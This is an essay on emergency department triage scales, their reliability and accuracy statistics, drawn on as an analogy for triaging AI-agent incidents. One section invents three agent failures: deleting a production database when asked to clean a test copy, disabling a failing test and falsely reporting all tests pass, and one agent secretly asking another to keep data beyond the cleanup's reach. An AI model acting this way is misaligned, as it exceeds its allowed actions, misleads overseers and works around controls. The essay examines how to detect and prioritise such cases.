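# How much of AI incident triage can safely be turned into protocol

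## What triage is, and what it means to write it as a protocol

Triage is sorting cases by how urgently they need attention, using limited information and before anyone has fully investigated them. The word is used mainly in emergency medicine, but companies that run AI agents now face the same task. Agents are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages. When one fails, someone or something has to decide whether to call a person at once, leave the failure for later or close the case. A protocol for this decision is a set of written rules that fix the level of urgency from stated observations. How much of the decision can a company safely write as a protocol, and how much must it leave to human judgment? Emergency departments have worked on the same question for decades and have measured their results.

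"Triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and originally described the sorting of agricultural products. *Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) gives three conditions for triage in the medical sense: care is at least modestly scarce; a health worker assesses each patient individually, usually after a brief examination; and that worker follows an established plan, usually an algorithm or a set of criteria. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* (Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues, 2011) notes that a department with no queue does not need triage. A triage nurse assigns each patient a place in that queue, and can do so without knowing what is wrong with the patient.

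Every triage plan has a purpose built into it, and Iserson and Moskop's history shows that these purposes differ. Dominique-Jean Larrey, a chief surgeon under Napoleon, wanted surgeons to treat the dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. John Wilson, a British naval surgeon, argued in 1846 for deferring men whose wounds were probably fatal, along with the lightly hurt. Under a surgical manual from the First World War, a soldier who needed a long operation might also have to wait if surgeons could treat a dozen others, nearly as badly hurt, in the same time. The same wounded man could therefore go first under one rule and wait under another. Emergency departments have an easier problem because they can eventually treat everyone. They take the most urgent patients first and the rest in order of arrival.

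### The four steps of the Emergency Severity Index

Most American emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts the share at 94%. A nurse works through four decision points, A to D, in order, and stops early if the patient is very ill.

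Ruth, an invented patient aged 61, walks in with pain in her upper abdomen that began at breakfast. She has vomited once, rates the pain 6 out of 10, and speaks in full sentences. She takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, for her blood pressure.

At decision point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. The handbook's examples include assisted breathing, defibrillation, a blood transfusion and drugs such as epinephrine. A brain scan for a stroke does not count, because it is a diagnostic test. A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention gets level 1, but Ruth clearly does not need one.

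At decision point B, the nurse checks for a high-risk situation, new confusion or lethargy, and severe pain or distress. Any of these means level 2. Some of the handbook's examples leave the nurse almost nothing to decide. A transplant recipient with a fever is level 2, and so is a pregnant patient whose systolic blood pressure is above 150, even with no other symptom. Other examples require judgment. Chest pain is level 2 if it is "suspicious" for a heart attack or a related condition, and the nurse must decide whether it is. A pain score alone does not determine the level. The nurse should consider level 2 for a score of 7 or more, but a patient with an injured limb and pain of 10 out of 10 can wait with ice and painkillers, while severe pain from a kidney stone calls for level 2.

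Ruth's score is below 7, but a heart attack can cause nausea and weakness without chest pain, and the handbook advises nurses to watch for this particularly in women. For abdominal pain, it lists five questions: whether the patient is pregnant or has recently given birth, shows signs of sepsis, shows signs of poor blood flow to the tissues, has had an abdominal injury, or has pain that resists painkillers, is constant or was at its worst from the start. None of these clearly applies to Ruth, whose pain comes and goes and has built up slowly. The handbook adds that the choice between levels 2 and 3 may still depend on vital signs, age and history. Some experienced nurses might stop here and assign level 2, but suppose Ruth's nurse goes on.

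Decision point C depends on how many different resources the patient will need before a doctor can decide where the patient goes next. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Under the handbook's counting rules, blood and urine tests together make one resource, a blood test and an X-ray make two, and oral medication makes none. Ruth will probably need laboratory tests, a scan and an intravenous drug for nausea, so she is at level 3. The level follows from the count by rule, but the count is a forecast of what a doctor will order. The Emergency Nurses Association holds that a patient should need the same general resources in any emergency department. But according to a footnote to one of its own examples, a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 in a department that takes throat cultures and level 5 in one that does not.

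At decision point D the nurse checks vital signs against numerical limits. For adults these are a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute and an oxygen saturation below 92%. Ruth's readings are 104, 18 and 97%, so only her heart rate is over the limit. *Appendix B. ESI Triage Algorithm, v. 4* (Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues, 2005) reads "Consider uptriage to ESI 2 if any vital sign criterion is exceeded." Under the current version, the nurse should reassess. In one of its worked cases, a 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain, vomiting and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3. Ruth's case is similar, but she takes a beta blocker that should be holding her heart rate down, which makes 104 more worrying. Under the handbook, nurses should take such drugs into account, but it gives no figure for how much. Level 2 and level 3 are therefore both defensible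 for Ruth under the written text.

Step D used to be stricter. In the first version of the ESI, a heart rate above 90 automatically moved an adult from level 3 to level 2. This produced too many false alarms at the first hospitals to use the scale, so version 2 raised the limit to 100 and only asked nurses to consider the change. The guidance on judgment at this step has also changed. The current handbook describes a 72-year-old woman with advanced lung disease and an infected cat bite, whose readings are outside all three limits. It moves her up to level 2 because the infection may explain the readings and her steroids may be muting her body's response to it. Training material for version 4, which had the same adult limits, kept a patient of this description at level 3 because her lung disease accounted for the readings.

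### Fixed rules, structured judgment and free judgment

Written triage instructions vary in how much judgment they leave to the person using them. A *fixed rule* sets the triage level from stated observations, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. The ESI has a few such rules. For example, a baby in the first 28 days of life with a temperature above 38.0°C gets at least level 2, regardless of the nurse's impression.

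Most of the ESI relies on *structured judgment*. The text sets the question, lists the facts to consider and limits the possible answers, and a person chooses the answer. The "high-risk situation" question and the reassessment at step D both work this way.

Under *free judgment*, there are no written instructions, and an experienced nurse looks over the waiting room and picks who goes next. Iserson and Moskop would not call this triage because it lacks an established plan, but the word is commonly used more broadly. The practice was common too. Farrohknia and colleagues cite a 2002 national survey that found 37 triage scales in Swedish emergency departments, and about 30 departments that used none.

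Changing a single verb can change how much judgment an instruction leaves to the nurse. For a baby between one and three months old with a fever, the ESI's algorithm sheet says to "consider" level 2, so the nurse has to decide. The handbook's chapter on vital signs makes it a rule that any baby under 90 days old with the same fever should get at least level 2.

If "protocol" means fixed rules alone, the ESI is only partly a protocol. The Emergency Nurses Association calls the level a nurse assigns a "summative clinical judgment" and intends the scale for nurses experienced in both emergency care and triage. In practice, nurses often depart from the written criteria. For version 5, the association removed two questions from step B because nurses in crowded departments had tended to assign levels by the number of free beds rather than the patient's condition.

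The association cites studies in which nurses gave Black patients and older patients less urgent levels than they should have had. This is a reason to want more fixed rules, because a rule based only on temperature or blood pressure leaves less room for such errors. But Farrohknia and colleagues note that a patient can have a life-threatening condition and normal vital signs, which is a reason to want fewer. A rule based on vital signs alone would miss that patient every time, whoever applied it. The case for a fixed rule therefore depends on whether the facts it can name separate serious cases from minor ones.

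### How to tell whether a triage decision was right

*Undertriage* means giving a serious case too low a priority, and *overtriage* means giving a minor case too high a one. If Ruth waits at level 3 and turns out to be having a heart attack, the nurse undertriaged her. Judging whether a case was undertriaged or overtriaged requires a *reference standard*, which is a later outcome or an expert answer to check the decision against.

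Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* that no generally accepted reference standard for urgency exists. Many studies use death soon after triage, or admission to intensive care, as a stand-in, which can mark good decisions as bad ones. For example, a patient with a severe allergic reaction belongs at level 1, gets epinephrine within minutes and may go home the same day, but a study that counts only deaths and intensive care will record that patient as overtriaged. Other studies use expert judgment instead. In *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients*, Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2014) had two triage experts agree on a level for each patient afterwards and counted every departure from it as an error. This avoids the problem with patients who recover quickly, but it mostly tests whether nurses apply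 the scale as experts do, and the experts could overlook the same things as the scale.

Once a study has a reference standard, it can report two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of serious cases that the nurse rated urgent. *Specificity* is the share of non-serious cases that the nurse rated not urgent. Both need a yes-or-no answer, so researchers have to cut the five levels in two. According to Wandl and colleagues, they commonly count levels 1 and 2 as urgent and levels 3 to 5 as not urgent, though some count only level 1. Here is an invented department with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are seriously ill:

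| | Rated level 1 or 2 | Rated level 3, 4 or 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 90 | 10 (undertriage) | 100 |
| Not serious | 270 (overtriage) | 630 | 900 |

Sensitivity is 90/100, or 90%, and specificity is 630/900, or 70%. The urgent group now holds 360 people, three in four of whom are not seriously ill. *Pediatric emergency triage systems*, a review of scales for children, explains that a scale with low sensitivity is unsafe, and that one with high sensitivity but low specificity can leave the truly urgent patients waiting behind the others. Overtriage is therefore also a risk. Lowering a heart rate limit from 100 to 90, for example, can catch more of the serious cases but will usually add false alarms.

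The cut also hides some errors. A patient who should have been level 1 and got level 2 still counts as a success.

Accuracy is separate from agreement. *Inter-rater reliability* is how far different raters give the same case the same level, and the usual measure of it is *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (2025), a guide for researchers, gives the general form:

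κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the raters agreed and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two nurses each see the same 100 patients and call them urgent or not urgent. Both say "urgent" for 10 patients and "not urgent" for 80. They disagree on the other 10, with each nurse calling five of those urgent. They agree on 90% of the patients. But each nurse called 15 patients urgent, and if they had assigned those ratings at random, they would still have agreed on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 of the patients. So kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each nurse had called half the patients urgent, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa depends on the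 mix of patients as well as on the raters, so it is risky to compare values from different hospitals.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a five-level scale that seems wrong, since a split between levels 2 and 3 is a smaller matter than a split between 1 and 5. *Weighted kappa* gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the two levels:

κ_w = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average penalty in the actual ratings, and Dₑ is the average penalty expected by chance. With linear weights, the penalty is the number of levels between the two ratings, and with quadratic weights, it is the square of that number.

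Kappa depends a good deal on the choice of weights. Suppose two nurses rate the same 100 patients, and each puts 20 at level 2, 60 at level 3 and 20 at level 4. They agree on 70 patients and differ by one level on the other 30. By chance they would agree on 44, differ by one level on 48 and differ by two levels on 8. For the same ratings, kappa is 0.46 without weights, 1 − 30/64, or 0.53, with linear weights, and 1 − 30/80, or 0.63, with quadratic weights.

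Researchers disagree about whether to weight kappa. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool and routine triage* (2026) uses a colour scale and defends quadratic weights because rating a red patient yellow is a less severe mistake than rating that patient green. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects that weighting plays down one-level disagreements and so overstates how reliable triage scales are. The objection has force for the ESI, because the standard weights penalise a disagreement between levels 2 and 3, which determines whether a patient gets prompt care or waits, no more than one between levels 4 and 5, which concerns whether the patient is expected to need one test or none. Most published triage studies nevertheless report weighted kappa, according to *Performance of a three-level triage scale in live triage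 encounters*, a study from Hong Kong.

High agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. Raters who correctly apply a fixed rule to the same facts will always agree, giving a kappa of 1, even if the rule puts the wrong patients first.

### Three failures of AI agents

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did, though legal definitions vary. The following three cases are invented. One engineer receives them all on the same morning and has a few minutes for each.

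**The deleted database.** A company asks an agent to delete old tables from a test copy of its database. The agent runs the deletion on production, the live database customers depend on. It reports this in its closing message.

**The disabled test.** An engineer asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. One automated test, code that checks whether the program behaves correctly, keeps failing. The agent disables the test and reports that the bug is fixed and all tests pass.

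A job-scheduling agent messages a storage agent, telling it to keep a second copy of some notes where the weekly cleanup will not reach them. Nobody asked the scheduling agent to do this. The storage agent does not reply, and the logs contain no record of a copy.

The deleted database is the easiest case to write as a fixed rule. Software can detect a deletion on a production system without understanding why it happened, and a company can decide in advance to alert a person immediately whenever one occurs. The agent's honest report helps, but the rule would work without it.

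The engineer who relies on the agent's report will close the case of the disabled test. The evidence is in the record of code changes, and a rule could flag every test that an agent switches off. But programmers also switch tests off for good reasons, when a test is out of date or fails at random. Someone has to check why the agent switched this one off, much as a nurse has to decide whether Ruth's heart rate of 104 means anything. No customer has lost anything yet. Whether the case counts as a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, depends on what the test was protecting.

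A rule would have little basis for classifying the odd instruction. The message has caused no damage, and it breaks no stated limit unless somebody had already forbidden that exact thing. It may be a harmless quirk of how the scheduling agent phrases its requests, or an early sign that the agent is working around the company's controls. The engineer has to give it a priority without knowing whether it is an AI incident. In a hospital, a patient whom a nurse wrongly sends to the back of the queue often gets visibly worse, which reveals the error. If the engineer closes this case and nothing further happens, there may never be an outcome that shows whether the decision was right.

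## Agreement studies: do nurses using the same scale give the same answer?

Under the ESI's text, level 2 and level 3 are both defensible for Ruth, the invented patient with abdominal pain, so two careful nurses could rate her differently. Researchers measure how often nurses disagree in two ways. Most ask a group of nurses to rate the same short case descriptions, which the researchers write themselves or take from hospital records. Others have two nurses independently rate the same real patient.

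Written cases are cheaper to use than live patients, and they give every nurse the same facts. They also avoid the need for several nurses to assess one patient at the same time, which few departments could arrange. *Assessment of inter-observer reliability of two five-level triage and acuity scales* (Worster, Gilboy and colleagues, 2004) used written cases to compare the ESI with the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale. Ten Canadian triage nurses trained for three hours, five on the ESI and five on the Canadian scale, and then rated 200 cases taken from local emergency departments. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.89 for the ESI and 0.91 for the Canadian scale.

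### Why some scales produce more agreement than others

Three meta-analyses pool such studies. *Reliability of the emergency severity index meta-analysis* (2015) covers 19 studies of the ESI from six countries. *The reliability of the Australasian Triage Scale* (2015) covers six studies of the five-level scale used in Australia. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?* (Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues, 2020) covers 13 studies of nurses and doctors using four scales to triage children.

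| Scale | Pooled coefficient, adults and children | Pooled coefficient, children only |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index | 0.791 | 0.810 |
| Manchester Triage System | – | 0.755 |
| Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale | – | 0.571 |
| Australasian Triage Scale | 0.428 | 0.25 |

The highest and lowest figures are far apart, but some come from very few studies. The Manchester figure comes from a single Dutch study, and the children's figure for the Australasian scale comes from three Australian ones. Just two studies raised a pooled figure for the ESI in children from 0.672 to 0.787. The meta-analyses also draw on both weighted and unweighted kappa, which can differ a lot for the same ratings. The verbal labels don't help compare the scales either, because the ESI and Australasian meta-analyses both describe reliability as "acceptable", at 0.791 and 0.428 respectively.

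If the gap is real, the most likely cause is the form of the instructions. The ESI is a short sequence of questions, while the Australasian scale, on which the Canadian one is modelled, has the nurse match the patient to descriptions of clinical features. Mirhaghi argues that such narrative scales give nurses much more freedom than an algorithm does, which may reduce agreement. Ebrahimi and colleagues also credit the ESI's simplicity, but they call it mostly objective and based on vital signs. That is hard to reconcile with the text of the scale, in which vital signs come last and only prompt the nurse to reconsider.

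Direct comparisons give this explanation less support than the pooled figures do. Worster and colleagues found no significant difference between the ESI and the Canadian scale on the same 200 cases, but their nurses already knew the Canadian scale and had only three hours with the ESI, which may have hidden an advantage of the ESI. In *FRENCH versus ESI*, Aubrion, Clanet and colleagues (2022) tested a French scale with about 100 listed complaints, signs and vital-sign criteria, which they describe as leaving nurses less freedom than the ESI. Sixteen experienced nurses used both scales, on different sets of cases, and agreed no better with the French scale (linear weighted kappa 0.52) than with the ESI (0.58).

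Agreement also depends on the type of case. In a study for the Australian government's triage training kit, 51 nurses rated 237 written cases, each rating about half (Gerdtz, 2024, *Emergency Triage Education Kit, 2nd edition, scenario validation final report*). The nurses averaged ten years of triage work, and the research team had already rewritten cases on which an earlier panel had disagreed. Unweighted kappa was 0.49 for one half of the cases and 0.46 for the other. For psychological distress and disturbed behaviour it fell to 0.37 and 0.25. In these cases the nurse has to judge how dangerous or distressed a person is, and temperature and pulse readings help little.

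At least 70% of the nurses chose the same level in only 132 of the 237 cases. Gerdtz recommends using those 132 for examinations and the other 105 for teaching, where an experienced nurse can discuss them with the class. A company could test its past AI incidents in the same way to find out where its written rules stop determining the answer, before it decides which incidents to leave to a rule.

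Nurses also have to know the current rules. *Reliability of the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale* describes a test with ten written cases, five of which should have changed level under guidelines revised in 2008. Kappa was 0.73 for the five unchanged cases and 0.50 for the others. Software that builds the criteria into the triage form may help. *Inter-rater reliability of a computerized presenting-complaint–linked triage system*, by Grafstein, Innes and colleagues, reports high agreement with one such system in live use.

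### Nurses who agree and are wrong together

Agreement is much less useful if the nurses agree on the wrong level. Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index*, measured both agreement and accuracy. They gave 87 ESI-trained nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States standard written cases, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality publishes with an official answer key. Agreement among the nurses was 0.730 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of raters and can give partial credit for near misses. But only 59.2% of their answers matched the key.

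The nurses were right most often on mid-urgency cases (76.4%), compared with 54% on low-urgency cases and 44.1% on high-urgency cases. They were also right more often about adults (66.2%) than about children (46.9%). Overall accuracy did not differ between the sites, and more experienced nurses did no better than the rest.

The researchers had expected poor results, and one of them, Scott Levin, owned a start-up with a tool meant to make triage more reliable. However, an earlier Swiss study had found nearly the same thing. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) gave 30 cases from the ESI handbook to 69 nurses in four hospitals. Alpha was 0.78, and 59.6% of the answers were correct. The nurses were right on 42.8% of level 1 cases, 47.8% of level 2 cases, and 70% or more of cases at levels 3 and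 4.

The Swiss nurses rated cases too low more often than too high (26.8% of cases compared with 13.6%). One level 1 case described a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and a fever, and 68 of the 69 nurses rated it less urgent than level 1. A second opinion from a colleague would almost never have corrected this error. Nor would the nurses' own doubts have helped much, since 78% felt confident or very confident about their ratings. In *Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital* (2014), nurses got 37.8% of their level 2 ratings wrong, and 99.2% of those wrong ratings were too low.

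An answer key is expert opinion, and some of the shortfall may come from errors in the key. The ESI's own answer for the woman with lung disease and an infected cat bite changed from level 3 to level 2 between versions. Jordi and colleagues also doubt that written cases are the best test of a nurse's skill. But when 68 of 69 trained nurses miss the intended answer with a printed copy of the algorithm in front of them, the written scale has failed to guide them as its designers intended, even if the nurses are right about the patient.

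Experience seems to improve accuracy only up to a point. In the French study, emergency nurses with at least five years' experience matched the ESI key in 52.9% of cases and second-year nursing students in 42.4%, so some clinical background helps. Among working triage nurses, the effect of experience is less clear. Accuracy in the Swiss study rose from 58.1% for nurses in their first year of triage to 67.2% for those in their fourth, but the trend was not statistically significant. Da Silva, Emi and colleagues (2017), in *Emergency Severity Index*, checked 538 Brazilian patient records and found no link between nurses' years of experience and whether they correctly predicted the resources a patient would use, the judgement required at step C of the ESI.

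### How weighted kappa flatters a scale

Mirhaghi, a co-author of the ESI and paediatric meta-analyses, objects that weighted kappa plays down disagreements of one level. This objection applies to many of the coefficients above. In a letter, Mirhaghi criticised a kappa of 0.871 from a Saudi study of the Canadian scale, where raw agreement was between 52% and 61% at every level. But Mirhaghi chose the wrong figure, because in the Saudi paper, *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)* (2015), 0.871 measures how consistently nurses repeated their own ratings. Between senior and junior nurses, kappa was 0.770 with weights and 0.632 without.

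The objection itself is sound, as an invented example shows. Two nurses rate the same 100 patients. The rows are the levels nurse A gave, and the columns are the levels nurse B gave.

| | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 4 | B: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 1** | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **A: 2** | 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| **A: 3** | 0 | 8 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 31 |
| **A: 4** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 14 | 3 | 22 |
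| **A: 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| **Total** | 10 | 24 | 31 | 22 | 13 | 100 |

The nurses agree on 60 patients and differ by one level on the other 40. If a one-level disagreement costs 1, the average penalty Dₒ is 0.40, with or without weights. Only the penalty expected by chance, Dₑ, changes:

- no weights: κ = 1 − 0.40/0.771 = 0.48
- linear weights: κ = 1 − 0.40/1.31 = 0.69
- quadratic weights: κ = 1 − 0.40/2.757 = 0.85

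By the verbal labels in Gerdtz's report, the same ratings show "moderate", "good" or "very good" agreement, depending on how kappa is weighted. Weighting penalizes larger disagreements more heavily, and kappa compares the nurses' disagreements with those expected by chance. Two nurses who assigned these levels at random would often be two, three or four levels apart. The real nurses never were, so weighting raises their score. Warrens (2011), in *Weighted kappa is higher than Cohen's kappa for tridiagonal agreement tables*, proved that weighting raises kappa for any table in which the raters sometimes disagree but never by more than one level, provided that larger disagreements carry larger penalties.

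Real triage ratings can come close to that condition. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* describes an early ESI study in Boston in which nurses and researchers gave the same level to 77% of patients and were one level apart on another 22%. Worster and colleagues defend quadratic weights by arguing that a split between levels 4 and 5 is small compared with one between 1 and 5. That is true, but if nurses hardly ever split between 1 and 5, a coefficient that gives them credit for avoiding such splits reveals little about the disagreements they do have.

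The split between levels 2 and 3 matters most because it decides whether a patient waits. In the invented table, 42 patients get level 1 or 2 from at least one nurse, and 16 of them get level 3 from the other. Whether those 16 wait depends on which nurse is at the desk. Kappa for this yes-or-no decision is 0.64, well below the 0.85 a paper using quadratic weights would report.

Van der Wulp's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Reliability and validity of emergency department triage systems*, concluded that the usual kappa weights give too much credit for mistriage. Weights designed for triage substantially lowered the measured reliability. In the Belgian study, the same comparison of nurses' answers with the key gave a kappa of 0.72 without weights, 0.84 with linear weights, 0.92 with quadratic weights and 0.79 with triage weights.

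Yarnold (2014), in *How to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability of Ratings Made on Ordinal Scales*, reanalyzed the data behind Worster and colleagues' nearly perfect scores by counting identical answers. Pairs of nurses using the Canadian scale gave the same level in 37.0% to 52.5% of cases, and the best ESI pair did so in 61.5%. Yarnold was promoting a rival statistic in a journal published by Yarnold's own company, but a count of matching answers does not depend on that statistic.

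Weighting may not explain the whole gap. If the best Canadian pair never differed by more than one level and spread the cases evenly over levels 2 to 5, its quadratic kappa would be about 0.81, below the published 0.91. The published figure may describe the average of five nurses' ratings, which is steadier than any one nurse's rating, but a department usually has only one nurse at the desk.

### What a written case leaves out

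By the time a nurse reads a written case, someone else has asked the questions, taken the vital signs and decided which facts to record. The study therefore tests only the last step, choosing a triage level from those facts. *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones*, a comment on the French study, argues that nurses read a poorly specified case differently at different times, which lowers the measured reliability of a scale that may be good.

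Engineers who triage the failures of AI agents work mostly from text, so in one respect a written case resembles their job more closely than it resembles nursing. But engineers have to find the relevant facts, which a written case already includes. To judge the disabled test, an engineer would first need to find the record of code changes, and a colleague who read only the agent's report would be rating different facts.

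Written cases also leave out the patient, whose skin colour, posture and breathing a nurse at the desk can see and hear. The evidence is mixed on whether this improves agreement. *Reliability and validity of the emergency severity index for pediatric triage* (2009) gives a weighted kappa of 0.77 for written cases and 0.57 for 498 real children, each rated independently by a triage nurse and a research nurse. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that Worster, Sardo and colleagues found the reverse in *Triage Tool Inter-rater Reliability* (2007), with 0.9 for live patients and 0.76 for written cases. Ebrahimi and colleagues' own pooled figures are close, at 0.709 for live patients and 0.740 for written cases.

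*Triage decisions differ for paramedics and physicians* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reports a Turkish study in which paramedics and emergency doctors in training rated 731 real patients on the five-level Australian scale and agreed on only 45% of them. The researchers thought agreement was lower than with paper cases because the patients were rated live, but the two groups also had different training. A live patient gives more clues than a written case, and two people may notice different ones.

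Using written cases may reduce nurses' accuracy most for the most urgent patients. Worster and colleagues had only one level 1 case among their 200 and saw little harm in that, because they thought even a lay person would recognise such patients at once. Yet the Swiss nurses recognised fewer than half of their level 1 cases, and most of them misjudged the cases with severe respiratory distress, which is surely easier to notice in a patient than in a written description. The studies also used different definitions of level 1. In version 3 of the ESI, which Worster and colleagues used, it meant a patient who had a breathing tube, was not breathing, had no pulse or was unresponsive. Version 4, which the Swiss hospitals used, asked whether the patient needed an immediate lifesaving intervention. Nurses can use that question to identify a patient before the pulse stops, but they have to use judgement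 to answer it.

Test conditions are also easier than a working shift in some ways. The Swiss nurses had an hour for their 30 cases, or two minutes each, and no patient interrupted them. They had no queue to manage, so a written test cannot detect the habit of assigning levels by the number of free beds. Paired live ratings might not detect it either, because two nurses facing the same full waiting room may both hold a patient at level 3 and so agree perfectly.

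## Accuracy studies: how often structured triage misses serious illness

The answer keys for written cases are expert opinion. Accuracy studies instead compare the triage levels nurses gave real patients with what happened to those patients afterwards.

Wandl and colleagues pooled 27 such studies of the ESI, with 510,777 adult patients.

| Reference standard | Pooled sensitivity | Range across studies | Pooled specificity | Range across studies |
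|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death soon after triage | 81.8% | 46–100% | 70.5% | 19–90% |
| Admission to intensive care | 81.5% | 55–100% | 81.7% | 41–97% |

On either standard, nurses using the scale missed almost one in five of the seriously ill. Wandl and colleagues put the critically ill at around 10% of emergency patients. In an invented department with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are critically ill, the intensive care figures give these counts:

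| | Rated level 1 or 2 | Rated level 3, 4 or 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Not critically ill | 165 | 735 | 900 |

One in three of the 247 patients in the urgent group is critically ill, compared with about one in 42 of the 753 who wait. The sorting helps, but 18 critically ill patients are in the group that waits.

These counts depend heavily on the assumed 10%. In a group of Californian departments, only 1.3% of patients went to intensive care. With the same sensitivity and specificity, nurses would find 11 of the 13 such patients per 1,000 and miss two, but they would also rate 181 other patients urgent. Fewer than 6% of the urgent group would then need intensive care. The same arithmetic applies to AI failures if serious ones are rare.

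Wandl and colleagues call missing one in five "clearly an unacceptable rate" for a department that relied on the ESI alone. They still think the scale performs reasonably well, because doctors and nurses later examine the patients it rated low. An AI incident closed by a rule gets no second look unless the company arranges one.

### How much the results vary

A hospital can learn little from the pooled averages about how its own nurses will perform. Twenty-two of the 27 studies each took place at a single hospital, and nine covered special groups, such as patients with cancer or sepsis. Some studies counted only level 1 as urgent, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Excluding the special groups raised pooled sensitivity only slightly for death, to 83.4%, and raised it to 87.0% for intensive care.

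*Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 66 studies of 33 triage scales, and 25 of those scales had only one published evaluation. The review did not pool results because they varied so much. It could compare only three scales: the ESI, the Canadian scale and the Manchester Triage System, in which the nurse picks one of 52 flowcharts by the patient's main complaint. Sensitivity for intensive care admission ranged from 0.58 to 0.88 in adults and from 0.71 to 0.93 in children, and no scale was clearly better. Results for a single scale also varied widely. Manchester's top level contained 21% of the adults who went to intensive care in one study and 79% in another.

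Nurses rating children agreed with one another much less on the Canadian scale than on the ESI, but nurses using the Canadian scale still found most of the very ill children. Three of the four evaluations behind the children's range of 0.71 to 0.93 tested the Canadian scale. None tested the ESI, so these results don't show which scale is more accurate.

### A third of the sickest patients, and 3.3% of everyone

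The largest single study, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), had less favourable results. It analysed 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in California run by the health care provider Kaiser Permanente. Five emergency doctors and three emergency nurses wrote definitions of undertriage and overtriage that software could apply to each patient's record. By these definitions, nurses mistriaged patients in 32.2% of visits, underestimating urgency in 3.3% and overestimating it in 28.9%.

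The undertriage rate was low, at 3.3%, but sensitivity was only 65.9% for high-acuity patients, those who turned out to need a critical intervention such as a breathing tube or certain emergency drugs. Nurses had put the other third at levels 3 to 5. They had put some patients with acute strokes who needed clot-dissolving drugs at level 4.

Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. In the invented department above, the 18 missed patients are 18% of the critically ill but only 1.8% of all patients. For the Californian departments, the published figures allow a similar count. Nurses rated 18.1% of all patients level 1 or 2. If p is the share of high-acuity patients, then

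0.659p + 0.166(1 − p) = 0.181

and p is about 0.03. So about 30 patients in every 1,000 were high-acuity, and nurses found 20 of them and missed 10. Those 10 are a third of the sickest patients but only 1% of everyone. Even if the nurses had missed all 30, the overall undertriage rate would have been only about 5%. A hospital that reports undertriage as a share of all visits could therefore fail nearly all of its sickest patients and still publish a small number.

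The 3.3% also includes both serious and trivial errors. For example, a patient at level 5 who had a single blood test counts as undertriaged. Sax and colleagues classed about a third of the undertriage as "meaningful" and suggested that the rest may matter less. But the rest includes 13,278 patients at level 2 who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival. Only 39% of patients who needed such an intervention had been assigned to level 1. The Swiss nurses' score on written level 1 cases was similar, so their poor result on those cases probably wasn't caused only by the test.

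Most of the overtriage has little to do with urgency. A patient at level 2 or 3 counts as overtriaged if doctors used fewer than two resources, so a nurse who expected a blood test and a scan was wrong if the doctor ordered only the blood test. The definitions also count both level 2 and level 3 as correct for patients who used two or more resources and needed no critical intervention. Ruth, the invented patient with abdominal pain, would fall into this group if she had her tests and went home. The study therefore cannot show how often nurses used level 2 to move patients to the front of the queue who could have waited at level 3.

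Nurses can also catch more of the seriously ill by rating more people urgent. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) analysed 418,025 stays at a Boston academic hospital that also used the ESI. Nurses there rated 39% of patients level 1 or 2, more than twice the Californian share. They caught 88% of the patients who died or went to intensive care within a day, but specificity was about 64%, compared with 83.4% in California. The comparison is rough because the Boston patients were sicker and the reference standards differed. Still, the ESI's written text does not determine how many patients nurses rate urgent. Even among the Californian departments, which belong to one organisation, undertriage rates varied threefold.

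### The results for children

The same Californian group repeated the study with 1,016,816 visits by children. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) reports that nurses rated 34.1% of these visits correctly, 58.5% too high and 7.4% too low.

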